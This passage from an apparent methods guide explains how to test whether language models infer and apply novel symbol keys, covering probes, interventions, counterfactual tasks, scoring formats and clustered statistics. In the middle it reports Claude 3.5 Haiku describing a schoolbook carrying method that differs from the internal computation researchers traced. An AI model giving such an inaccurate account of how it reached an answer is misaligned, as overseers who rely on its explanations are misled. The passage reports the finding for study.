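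Guo and colleagues used the F1 score to compare model judges with their human graders. The score combines the share of flawed solutions that a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 76% when it judged whole solutions and 83% when it checked them step by step. An F1 score needs to be compared with what a judge would get by rejecting everything. About 60% of the solutions to the 146 answer-finding problems were flawed, so such a judge would score 75% on them, only one point below Gemini's score on whole solutions. This comparison is rough because the full set also contained proofs.

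A tester who uses a novel encoding can avoid most of these problems. The tester knows the key, so a program can check every step that follows the fixed format. If a model writes its steps in free prose, a judge can extract its claims, such as "gup stands for 8", for the program to check. The tester can measure the judge's reliability by planting a known error in some replies and leaving others unaltered. Without the unaltered replies, a judge that always reports an error would get a perfect score.

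### Reading the internal states

If a model can decode symbols without writing out the steps, even perfect tests of the written steps may miss where the mapping is. Researchers with access to the model's internal states, also called hidden states, can look for the mapping there. These states are long lists of numbers produced by each of the layers that process the text in sequence.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoX*, did this with multiple-choice questions in which they had encoded some of the words, using codes such as Morse and emoji strings. They put the code table in the prompt. Like Fang and colleagues, they used the logit lens, comparing the probability of the decoded words with that of the answer options at each layer. In three small general-purpose models, the probability of the decoded words peaked in earlier layers than that of the answers. The researchers conclude that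 the models decode the words before solving the question.

We would expect that order from a model that uses the key, but guessing from context could also produce it. In one encoded question, "Which of these three elements has the most mass per nucleon?", the code hides "three", "has", "the", "most" and "mass". A model that can read only the remaining words might still guess "mass" before choosing an element. The researchers also counted the opening fragments of words, such as "wa" for "water", which many other words share.

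Testing with an inconsistent code, which has no key to learn, would help separate these explanations. If the hidden words still rose in the early layers, the cause would be context. Low accuracy on encoded questions is another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the three models, answered 72% of the questions correctly in plain text but 27% with five words encoded. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so any decoding inside the model did little to help it answer.

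A probe is a more flexible way to read internal states. It is a small program trained to predict some fact, such as which digit a symbol stands for, from the model's internal numbers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews work that found that internal states held information about whether an answer would be correct before the model had written out the relevant reasoning. Stopping the model at that point reduced accuracy little or not at all. According to the review, such results do not identify one layer or internal object as the place where reasoning happens.

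Probes can mislead because they can learn the mapping themselves. Suppose a tester records the internal state at "gup", "bax" and the other symbols in many prompts that all use the same key, and trains a probe to predict the digit from that state. The state almost certainly identifies the symbol, so the probe can learn from its training labels that gup goes with 8. It would then score 100% even if the prompts contained no examples and the model did not represent which digit each symbol stood for.

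As a control, the tester trains a second probe on the same states but assigns each symbol a false digit chosen at random. If this probe does as well as the first, both have only learned a ten-entry table matching symbols to digits.

A better test uses a new random key in each prompt and evaluates the probe on keys it was not trained on. The symbol alone then gives no information about the digit, so a probe with only the symbol would be right one time in ten. If the probe does much better, the model must have combined the symbol with the examples. Deleting the example that contains gup is a further check, because it should reduce the probe's accuracy on that symbol to about one in three.

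### Changing the internal states

A successful probe shows that the digit is present in the model's internal state, but the model may not use it. Changing that state gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the answer depends on the state, just as altering a written step tests whether the answer depends on the text.

A researcher could do this with the original digit code and a version that swaps the meanings of "gup" and "bax", so that "gup bax dof" means 486. The researcher would run both prompts and copy the internal state at the final "gup" from the second run into the first. If the model takes the digit from that state, its answer should change from 846 to 446. Because 446 is wrong under both keys, the model is very unlikely to reach it by guessing or by going back to the examples.

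As a control, copying the state from another prompt with the original key should leave the answer at 846. If that copy also changes the answer, the intervention is damaging the model rather than replacing a digit. A failed attempt at one layer does not show that the model lacks the mapping. In an early layer, the state may identify only the symbol, which is the same in both prompts. In a late layer, the model may already have passed the digit on.

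Intervention experiments provide some evidence that internal states can improve accuracy in ways usually credited to written steps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* describes experiments in which adjusting a small number of internal features linked to reasoning improved accuracy when the model was not asked for written steps. In larger models, the gain was close to that from writing steps. However, these features affect reasoning in general, so the experiments do not show where a model stores a particular key.

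Such experiments require access to a model's internal states, which developers have for their own models but outside testers rarely have for the leading closed ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Each step it described is correct arithmetic, so checking the steps would have found no error.

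## When a wrong answer hides a mapping the model has

A wrong answer can mislead a tester as easily as a right one. GPT-4 solved shift ciphers almost perfectly when numbers replaced the letters, so its poor scores with letters did not show that it couldn't apply a shift. Before treating failures as evidence that a model lacks a mapping, a tester needs to know how often a model with the mapping would also fail.

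In the invented digit code, "gup bax dof" means 846. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the mapping. If a model with the mapping gets such items right 95% of the time, one wrong answer lowers that probability to about 5%. If something about the format cuts that accuracy to 40%, the same wrong answer lowers the probability only to about 38%.

Repeating the test may not reveal whether the model has the mapping, because the same obstacle could make it fail every item. The obstacle might be the way the symbols split into tokens, a need to count, the length of the message or the layout of the reply. Suppose the model has a 50% probability of having the mapping, and a 30% chance of facing such an obstacle if it does. Then even a hundred wrong answers can't lower the probability that it has the mapping below 23%.

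### A familiar task and its altered twin

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced a design that separates some of these causes. They took 11 tasks that language models usually do under standard conditions and made a version of each that keeps the procedure but changes an assumption. For example, they tested two-digit addition in base 10 and in other bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when its sum reaches nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9.

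A model might fail the altered task because it ignored the instruction and kept using base 10. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer differs between the two versions. For addition, they asked for the next whole number. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10, but 20 in base 9.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The tested version dates from March 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive.

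| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Addition, asked to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, with steps and 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 scored 23.4% in base 9 when given only the bare instruction. It passed 90% of the checks on whether it understood the base, so misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of the errors. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 88.4%, so a tester who had stopped at the bare instruction would have greatly underrated it.

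Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap. Accuracy in base 9 was still 11.5 points lower than in base 10, and going from eight examples to 16 had added only 2.6 points. They conclude that GPT-4 relied partly on procedures specific to base 10. Familiarity explains the lower base-9 accuracy better than difficulty does. As they note, base-9 addition may be harder because its sums have more digits on average. But GPT-4 reached 99.9% in base 8, which has even longer sums but is much more common than base 9 in text about computing.

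Asking GPT-4 for steps also changed its accuracy, raising it in base 9 and lowering it by 22 points in base 8. A tester who tries only one style of prompt can't tell how much of a low score comes from the prompt.

Anthropic's Claude 1.3 got fewer than 1% of the base-9 sums right, but it also failed more than half of the comprehension checks. Its score on the sums is therefore weak evidence about whether it could have added in base 9 if it had understood what base 9 was.

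A model can pass the check and still fail the task. In another pair of tasks, GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of three objects from a description that used compass directions. With the usual axes and a request for steps, it placed all three correctly 98% of the time. With the axes turned through 180 degrees, it did so 9% of the time, even though it stated the new directions correctly in every check. Part of that drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring, since GPT-4 placed 36% of the individual objects correctly on the turned axes.

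Some altered tasks also need an extra step. Wu and colleagues asked models for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. Encoded tasks always need an extra step, because the model has to decode the message before it can use it.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Researchers have argued about whether extra work of this kind explains models' failures on letter-string analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most problems of this type, and they took its results as evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy.

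Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar problems. They put a shuffled alphabet in the prompt, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and moved letters two places instead of one. In that alphabet, if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students still did well.

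This result shows that GPT-3's success with the ordinary alphabet did not carry over, but it is less clear why. GPT-3 did well on two types of problem, removing a repeated letter and sorting a sequence. Hodel and West point out that these require only deleting or rearranging the letters shown, not supplying a new one from the alphabet. When they tested GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet with one-place changes, its accuracy was at least 30% of its original level on every problem type except one. They accept this as a sign that GPT-3 could process the new alphabet, but it is a weak check because a model could retain 30% of its accuracy and still have trouble reading the alphabet.

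Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used a stricter check in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which extends their earlier work in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and also made up alphabets of non-letter symbols. On the simplest problems, people scored 75% and GPT-4 scored 45%, averaged over all the alphabets. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became stranger, while GPT-4's fell, most of all with symbols.

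In the check, GPT-4 had to name the letter after or before a given one. It always got the next letter right. It got the previous letter right 97% of the time when the shuffle had moved either letter, and always otherwise. GPT-4 could therefore read the order of an unfamiliar alphabet, so its failures on the analogies must have arisen later, in finding the rule, applying it or writing the answer.

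The gap between people and GPT-4 was much smaller on harder problems. When the problem also required one generalisation, such as applying a change in single letters to pairs of letters, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) later used Lewis and Mitchell's prompts with Llama 3.1 70B and found the same decline as the alphabet departed further from the usual order.

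Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell's earlier paper. They argued that the failures are not evidence about analogy, because a shuffled alphabet forces a model to work out each letter's position in a list and language models are bad at counting. To test this, they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of about 200 people recruited online. Without code, it did much worse.

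Human accuracy on this test was modest. According to the published error counts, GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right, or 58%. It solved 28 of the 30 one-place problems that involved extending a sequence or changing a letter to its neighbour, but none of the 20 problems that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule. In one sorting problem, for example, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the puzzle's alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For the new string h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Marking "h a q r j" wrong doesn't show that the model failed to find a rule, because the example fits both.

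The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten problems that extended a sequence by a two-place step. GPT-4 got nine wrong, each time assuming that the step was one place instead of measuring it with code. In the tenth, it measured the step with code and answered correctly. Ten problems is a small sample, and the model chose when to use code, but the errors are exactly what miscounting would produce.

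The main comparison is weaker because the two conditions differed in more than code. Without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning as well, and the researchers regenerated its reply whenever it refused to commit to an answer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two studies that identify explicit reasoning, rather than a larger model, as what makes language models count letters reliably. Written reasoning alone might have produced much of the improvement, and a run with reasoning but no code would have measured its effect.

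Lewis and Mitchell argue that these problems don't require counting, because a solver can change a letter to the next one by finding it in the printed alphabet and reading off its neighbour. Their check supports this for one-place problems, since GPT-4 could do it. The check leaves open whether counting is needed for two-place steps, where the solver has to measure a distance, or when a model must find the rule and apply it without writing anything down. They did not test prompts that ask for step-by-step working.

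The results don't conflict. GPT-4 could read a shuffled alphabet. It often failed to solve analogies in that alphabet when it answered directly, but it solved many more when it could write out steps and run code. The researchers still disagree about whether the steps and code removed an unrelated obstacle or supplied part of the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

### Changing how the symbols look

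A tester can also look for a hidden mapping by presenting the same problem differently. For example, the models that solved ConceptARC puzzles as rows of numbers did far worse with images of the same grids, and smaller changes in presentation can also affect performance.

Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *UNVEILING*, tried this with linguistics-competition puzzles like those in *LINGOLY-TOO*. Models did worse on puzzles whose words contain many meaningful parts. The researchers marked the boundaries between these parts in nine puzzles that had been difficult for models, which in English would be like writing "unhelpful" as "un help ful". Llama 3 70B's average score rose from about 27% to 50%. The model improved on eight puzzles, by 15 to 60 percentage points, and scored zero on the ninth both times.

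Choudhary and colleagues conclude that models need tokenizers better suited to particular languages. Tokens may well be part of the problem, since a model that receives a word split in the wrong places has to reassemble it before comparing its parts with those of other words. But the annotators used grammars of the languages and the puzzles' answers to place the boundaries, so the marks supplied part of the solution, such as where "un" ends. Changing the marker from a space to an @ sign made little difference, although the two markers could split the text into tokens differently.

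The weakest models hardly benefited from the marks. Improving the presentation can't create an ability, so a gain is evidence that the model already had it. The absence of a gain is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the new presentation may still hide it.

In the digit code, putting spaces between the syllables easily avoids this confound. If the prompt already lists all ten syllables, the spaces reveal nothing about what the syllables mean.

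In *Speak It Out*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) replaced symbols with words. In one task, a block of identical digits in rows of numbers moves one, two or three places, and the model has to work out the move. GPT-4 solved 59.7% of these problems in their original form, 81.6% when a short program described each row in words, and 62.2% when it wrote the descriptions itself.

The program merged runs of identical digits and counted them, so GPT-4 no longer had to count. Most of the benefit seems to have come from this rather than from the use of words. The two versions also differed in that the program's descriptions replaced the numbers, whereas GPT-4's own descriptions appeared beside them. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step about the original rows raised its score by only 1.4 points, so written steps don't always overcome a difficulty with counting.

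A second task, in which the model has to supply the brackets that close a given string, gives cleaner evidence. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% when each bracket became a phrase such as "open square bracket". The phrases contain the same information as the brackets, with no counting or grouping done for the model. GPT-4 evidently could match brackets in some cases where it had failed with the symbols, possibly because neighbouring brackets can merge into a single token.

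### Answers that the output misses

A model's internal states may contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) reported a large gap between internal states and output in Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The researchers used logic problems with three possible answers (true, false and unknown), each correct for a third of the problems. They took the model's choice to be the complete answer it assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write a reply.

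They also trained probes to predict the right answer from the model's internal states. The table gives results for the 9B model on 1,000 problems with different vocabulary from the probes' training problems.

| How the researchers read the answer | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on the internal state just before the answer | 83.0 |
| Most probable first token | 56.8 |
| Most probable complete answer | 33.3 |
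| Most probable complete answer, after correction | 60.2 |

Choosing the most probable complete answer did no better than guessing, because it gave "unknown" for 999 of the 1,000 problems. The correction adds a fixed amount to each answer's score. Yan and colleagues set these amounts so that the three answers came up about equally often on a separate set of problems, without using their correct answers.

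In one example, the correct answer was "true", but the model gave "unknown" a higher score, −3.49 compared with −5.89 for "true". (A score closer to zero means a higher probability.) The correction did not change the score for "unknown", but it raised the score for "true" by 3.25 to −2.64, which made "true" the model's choice. The score for "false" rose by 1.55 but remained the lowest.

Because the same amounts apply to every problem, they contain no information about any particular one. If the model's scores had been unrelated to the problems, the correction would have spread the model's choices over the three answers but left about a third of them right. Instead, it fixed 371 wrong answers and made 102 right ones wrong. Setting the amounts from just 25 problems worked nearly as well, with an average accuracy of 58.0%.

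The probe's 83% is weaker evidence than the corrected scores, which come from the model's own output. The probe was trained on about 2,000 problems with known answers and may rely on information that the model does not use. Probes trained on random labels stayed at chance, which rules out the simplest way for a probe to succeed on its own.

Yan and colleagues write that many apparent failures of reasoning are "merely expression failures". Their results support this only for some models and one way of scoring. The correction did not help Pythia, an older family of open models, and the researchers did not test free-form replies or encoded messages. Comparing first tokens instead of complete answers already raised accuracy from 33% to 57%, so the scoring method caused much of the drop.

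Anyone testing an encoding should look at the wrong answers before interpreting the score. If the model chooses the same option almost every time on a multiple-choice version, the tester should suspect a bias towards that option. If its wrong answers vary and mostly match the symbols it saw, such as 849 for 846, the model is probably getting particular entries of the key wrong.

### What code tools change

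Letting a model run code removes some obstacles, but it also changes what a correct answer shows. In Webb and colleagues' test, GPT-4 wrote and used its own programs without being told to, mostly to find letters in a list. Because the programs located the letters and the model worked out the rule, its correct answers can support a claim about analogy, but not a claim that GPT-4 could keep track of an unfamiliar order unaided.

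In the digit code, programs can do quite different parts of the task:

| What the program does | What a correct answer then supports |
|---|---|
| Looks up each symbol in a key that the model typed in | The model inferred the key, and the program applied it |
| Splits a string such as "gupbaxdof" into its symbols | The model inferred and applied the key but may be unable to split strings reliably |
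| Tries all 3,628,800 keys and keeps those that fit the examples | The model can turn the problem into a search, and the program found the key |

A tester can tell these apart only by saving the programs as well as the answers. The search program is a real achievement, and GPT-6 Astra used one to complete the key to the Napoleonic letter. But a model that relies on it may not have a mapping for "gup" until the program finishes.

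Whether to allow code depends on the claim being tested. To learn whether a system deployed with a code tool can decode messages, a company needs the score with code, because switching the tool off would underrate the system. The score without code is the relevant one for what the model can infer from a prompt, though the score with code helps to diagnose failures. If the score rises from 30% to 95% when the model can run code, that suggests the obstacle was counting, splitting or bookkeeping, provided the program did not search for the key.

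### Finding the cause of a failure

When a model does badly on the digit code, the tester can run the following tests in order, starting with those that rule out the simplest explanations. The tests use the original prompt with four solved examples, beginning with "rux lom jat = 307".

1. Ask a question that tests the set-up. "How many digits does the number 'rux jat' have?" is a good one. The intended answer is two, because the number is 37. A model that takes rux to mean 300 would answer three. It would not be misreading the examples, since they allow that interpretation, so the tester should state in the prompt that each symbol is one digit and start again.

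2. Give the same task in familiar symbols. The example becomes "three zero seven = 307" and the question becomes "eight four six". The layout, the length and the grading stay the same. If the model still fails, the cause is not the novel code. It may be adding a comma or a sentence that the grading script rejects, or running out of space before it answers.

3. Ask about one symbol at a time, in separate conversations. "Which digit does gup stand for?" needs no long answer and no assembly. All ten symbols should come up, with several different keys, because a guess is right one time in ten. A model that does well here has the key, even if it can't decode a message with it.

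4. Shorten the messages. If a model reads each symbol correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get 91% of three-symbol numerals right, 78% of eight-symbol ones and 69% of twelve-symbol ones. A score close to these figures means that small errors are adding up. A sudden collapse between eight symbols and twelve points to something else, such as losing its place.

5. Vary written steps and code separately. The tester runs the same items with neither, with steps only, with code only and with both. Webb and colleagues' comparison lacked the run with steps only.

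Scoring each symbol of a longer answer gives some of the same information as asking about symbols one by one, but averaging the scores can mislead. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) scored short letter strings this way, using the ordinary alphabet. Under one rule, the first letter moves back a place and the others stay the same, so b c d becomes a c d. After two solved examples, Google's Gemma got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter right every time. An average over the letters would make Gemma look fairly competent, although it usually got the only letter that tests the rule wrong. In the digit code every symbol needs decoding, so an average over symbols does not have this flaw.

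A model can also pass one test of the mapping and fail another. In Lewis and Mitchell's tests, GPT-4 could name almost any letter's neighbour but still failed many of the analogies. Likewise, a model that decodes single symbols correctly and long numerals badly has the mapping but can't reliably use it on messages of that length. The tester should report both findings, since saying only that the model "has" or "lacks" the mapping would leave one out.

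If a change to the prompt fixes the problem, the tester should run the new prompt on fresh keys and messages. Some prompts do better by luck, so reporting the best score from 20 prompts will overrate the model. If no change helps, a model that answers the set-up question correctly and reads "eight four six" as 846 but still gets only about one symbol in ten right has probably not inferred the key. Printing the key in the prompt then shows whether the model can use a key it is given.

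## A complete evaluation, from design to report

The invented digit code is small enough to take through a whole evaluation. All the results for it below are also invented, to show how a tester would read them.

### The design

The tester first writes down the claim: "Without code tools, the model can infer a random ten-symbol key from four examples and decode at least 85% of new four-digit strings." A program then draws 40 random keys and 25 strings for each key, for a total of 1,000 items. The strings run from 0000 to 9999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Each item goes to the model in a separate conversation.

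The prompt lists the ten symbols and specifies that each stands for a different digit and that strings read from left to right. Its four examples have the same lengths as the earlier ones and together include all ten symbols. The model writes one line per symbol and puts its answer on the last line, where a script can check it.

The tester adds four further measurements with the same keys:

- Remove one of the two-symbol examples from each prompt (for the key used so far, "bax fep = 42"), so that nothing shows which of those two symbols is 4 and which is 2.
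- Swap the values of two symbols in the examples, so that the same encoded string has a new right answer.
- Ask the model, in a separate conversation for each key, what all ten symbols stand for.
- Check every written line against the key, then alter one line in 200 of the replies and have the model continue from there.

### Forty keys, not a thousand items

Suppose the model decodes 820 of the 1,000 strings, or 82%. If the items were independent, the 95% interval would be ±1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 1,000), or about ±2.4 points. The true score would then probably lie between 79.6% and 84.4%, so the tester would reject the claim of 85%.

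But each key has 25 items, and they tend to succeed or fail together. A model that has confused two symbols of a key, for example, can decode only the 41% of four-digit strings that contain neither. Suppose the scores for the 40 keys are as follows:

| Number of keys | Strings right, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 23 |
| 10 | 11 |

The model scores 95% on 30 of the keys and 44% on the other ten, so the average of 82% describes neither group.

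The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a key are. It is 0 if sharing a key makes no difference and 1 if all the items under a key succeed or fail together. For these scores it is about 0.3. The design effect turns it into a correction for the number of items, where m is the number of items per key:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2

The 1,000 items therefore provide about as much information as 122 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 8.2), so the interval is about ±7 points. The true score could be anywhere from 75% to 89%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim of 85%.

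*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting such an effective number into other formulas is only a rough method. A tester can avoid this approximation by treating the scores for the 40 keys as the data. Their standard deviation is about 22 points, so the standard error is 22/√40, or 3.5 points, and the interval is again about ±7 points.

More items under the same keys would hardly help. The table shows the interval for a score of 82% and a correlation of 0.3.

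| Keys | Items per key | Total items | Worth in independent items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 122 | ±6.8 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 132 | ±6.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.4 |

A program can easily draw new keys, so 200 keys with five items each would have been a better design. One item per key would give the narrowest interval, but the tester could no longer see that the model fails on particular keys.

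The correlation has to be estimated from the data because it varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of a large multiple-choice test by school subject and found a median correlation of only 0.001 in the differences between pairs of models, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of 1.9.

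Accounting for related questions can make a score much less certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules and estimated that they were worth about 130 independent ones. For a score near 74%, that widens the confidence interval from about ±1 point to nearly ±8. The top three models were within one point of each other, and statistical tests at the level of rules could not separate them.

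A test may even use only one key. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted 501 texts with each of nine methods, and used a shift of three for every Caesar cipher text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of the Caesar texts, which is good evidence that it can decode that shift but very little evidence about the other 24. In Musawi and Lu's tests, for instance, GPT-4o did much worse at a shift of nine than at a shift of three.

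### Two models with the same score

Suppose the tester runs the whole evaluation on two models, and both score 82% on the main test. These figures are invented too.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples present: strings right | 82% | 82% |
| One example removed: strings with either affected symbol right | 41% | 80% |
| One example removed: other strings right | 83% | 82% |
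| Two values swapped: both the old and the new answer right | 72% | 5% |
| Keys stated without an error | 30 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Correct answers with every written line correct | 98% | 98% |
| Answer follows an altered line | 90% | 88% |

The swap figures cover only strings that contain a swapped symbol, since the other answers do not change.

About 590 of the 1,000 strings contain at least one of the two symbols that no longer have an example. Two keys fit the remaining evidence equally well, so a model that relies on the examples will get at most half of these strings right on average. Model A scored 41%, half its usual 82%, as expected if it guessed between the two keys. Model B scored 80%, which is far too high for a model relying on the examples, so it must have got the missing values from somewhere else.

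A smaller excess may be due to chance rather than a leak. A model may consistently use one of the two possible keys, which makes the 15 or so affected strings under that key all right or all wrong. The 590 strings then amount to 40 coin tosses, and a model that made no other mistakes would score 65% or more about 4% of the time, and 80% or more only about once in 10,000 tries.

The results with swapped values support the same conclusion. Model A usually changed its answer when the examples changed. Model B mostly repeated its old answer, so the values it used did not come from the examples.

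The tester finds the cause in the prompts. The script printed the list of ten symbols in digit order, beginning "lom, vab, fep, rux", so Model B could read the whole key from the list by counting from zero. The tester had changed only the examples in the swapped version, so the list still gave the old key. If the script had reordered the list to match each swapped key, Model B would have passed that test too, and only the missing example would have exposed the leak.

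The tester can conclude that Model A infers random keys from examples and uses them. It stated 30 of the 40 keys perfectly, which suggests a true rate between about 60% and 86%. If the ten keys it stated wrongly are also the ten with low scores, and each has two symbols reversed, then the stated keys explain most of its errors. The tester can't settle the 85% claim without trying more keys.

The results for Model B show only that it can decode messages with a key it reads from an ordered list. They don't show that it can't infer a key, because the test never required it to. The tester should shuffle the list and run Model B again on new keys.

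The last three rows of the table don't distinguish the two models. Model B stated its keys well, wrote correct steps and depended on them, but the steps used values from the wrong source.

A script can check a stated digit key, but a rule written in prose may need a model as the grader. Asking that grader to judge the same answer repeatedly adds little, because a grader that misreads a rule tends to misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item on one benchmark and found that the ten were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

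### Exact matches and near misses

The main score above counts a string as right only if all four digits match. Maskey and colleagues also scored how close each reply came to the right answer, counting single-character edits as Li and colleagues did:

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text

This measure gives high scores to wrong answers that resemble the original message. When the message was "Success is the sum of small efforts", Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts" and scored 0.83. The sentence is a popular saying, so the model may have completed it from memory. In another case, "The parties agree to settle the dispute" came out as "the answers judge to settle the dispute". The full sentence scored 0.86, although it makes no sense.

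Maskey and colleagues scored random filler text against the right answers and got a similarity of about 0.18 rather than zero, because any two stretches of English share some letters in roughly the same places. A similarity of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model decoded half the message.

Similarity scores can also hide differences between models. Without solved examples, GPT-4o decoded 66% of the Caesar messages exactly and GPT-4o-mini 41%, but their similarity scores were 0.88 and 0.86. Maskey and colleagues take the smaller model's high similarity as a sign that it partly understands the cipher. That is plausible, but a model that reads some of the words and fills in the others from context would also score high.

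With random digits, a model can't fill gaps from context, so a score for single symbols is easier to interpret. In the invented results, the model that scores 82% on whole strings would get about 94% of the symbols right. The higher figure makes it easy to overlook that the model fails to find the full key a quarter of the time. But the symbol score is useful for the ten poor keys. If the model gets about 80% of the symbols right on those, it has probably worked out eight of a key's ten entries.

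Exact matching rejects correct answers in the wrong format. The tester should decide in advance whether "8 4 6 2" counts as 8462, write that rule into the script, and report how many replies the script could not parse.

### Open answers and multiple choice

Offering four possible answers would simplify marking but make the test much easier to pass. The chance of a correct blind guess would rise from one in 10,000 to one in four. A model that can interpret only the first symbol would almost always fail to write the whole string. Given four options, it would choose correctly about 86% of the time if the three wrong ones were random strings, because few of those would start with the right digit.

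*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares question formats using 300 school arithmetic problems and 300 short deduction problems. Five models answered each problem in open, multiple-choice and true-or-false form. Trained graders then read the models' working so the researchers could compare it with the final choice. The table shows some of the largest gaps, in percent.

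| Model and problems | Format | Right choice | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | Five options, "Something else" is right | 17 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, deduction | Five options, "Something else" is right | 84 | 42 |
| Gemma 7B, arithmetic | True or false, "True" is right | 98 | 57 |
| Gemma 7B, arithmetic | True or false, "False" is right | 10 | 46 |

GPT-3.5 solved most of the arithmetic problems but seldom chose "Something else" when none of the listed numbers matched its result. It scored 80% when the same problems were posed as open questions, so the multiple-choice format hid some of its ability. On the deduction problems, the format instead inflated GPT-4o's score. When the correct answer isn't listed, a model's wrong answer will often be missing too, and the model then gets credit for choosing "Something else" despite its mistake.

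Gemma answered "True" to nearly everything, so it would have scored 98% on a test that offered only correct answers to confirm and 10% on one that offered only incorrect answers. The researchers also saw the model calculate slightly wrong results and then reach the correct answer by picking the nearest option.

All five models are old, and the newest closed one is GPT-4o, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to current models. But the scoring problems come from the formats, so a better model doesn't remove them. If a test of an encoding has to use multiple choice, each wrong option should differ from the right one in a single symbol, and every symbol should be the one that differs in some option. The correct option should also appear equally often in each position. The tester should still give some of the items as open questions to see whether the scores agree.

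### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

A model may answer the same item differently on another try. Setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero does not fully prevent this. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, explains that the hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on how many requests it is handling. The tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and in a long chain of reasoning one changed word can lead to many others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each of its test runs ten times and found that scores still varied at temperature zero, sometimes more than at a higher setting.

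Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being tested. At temperature zero, a model that usually answers a question correctly 60% of the time may always get it right, and one that does so 40% of the time may never get it right. He recommends asking each question several times and averaging its results.

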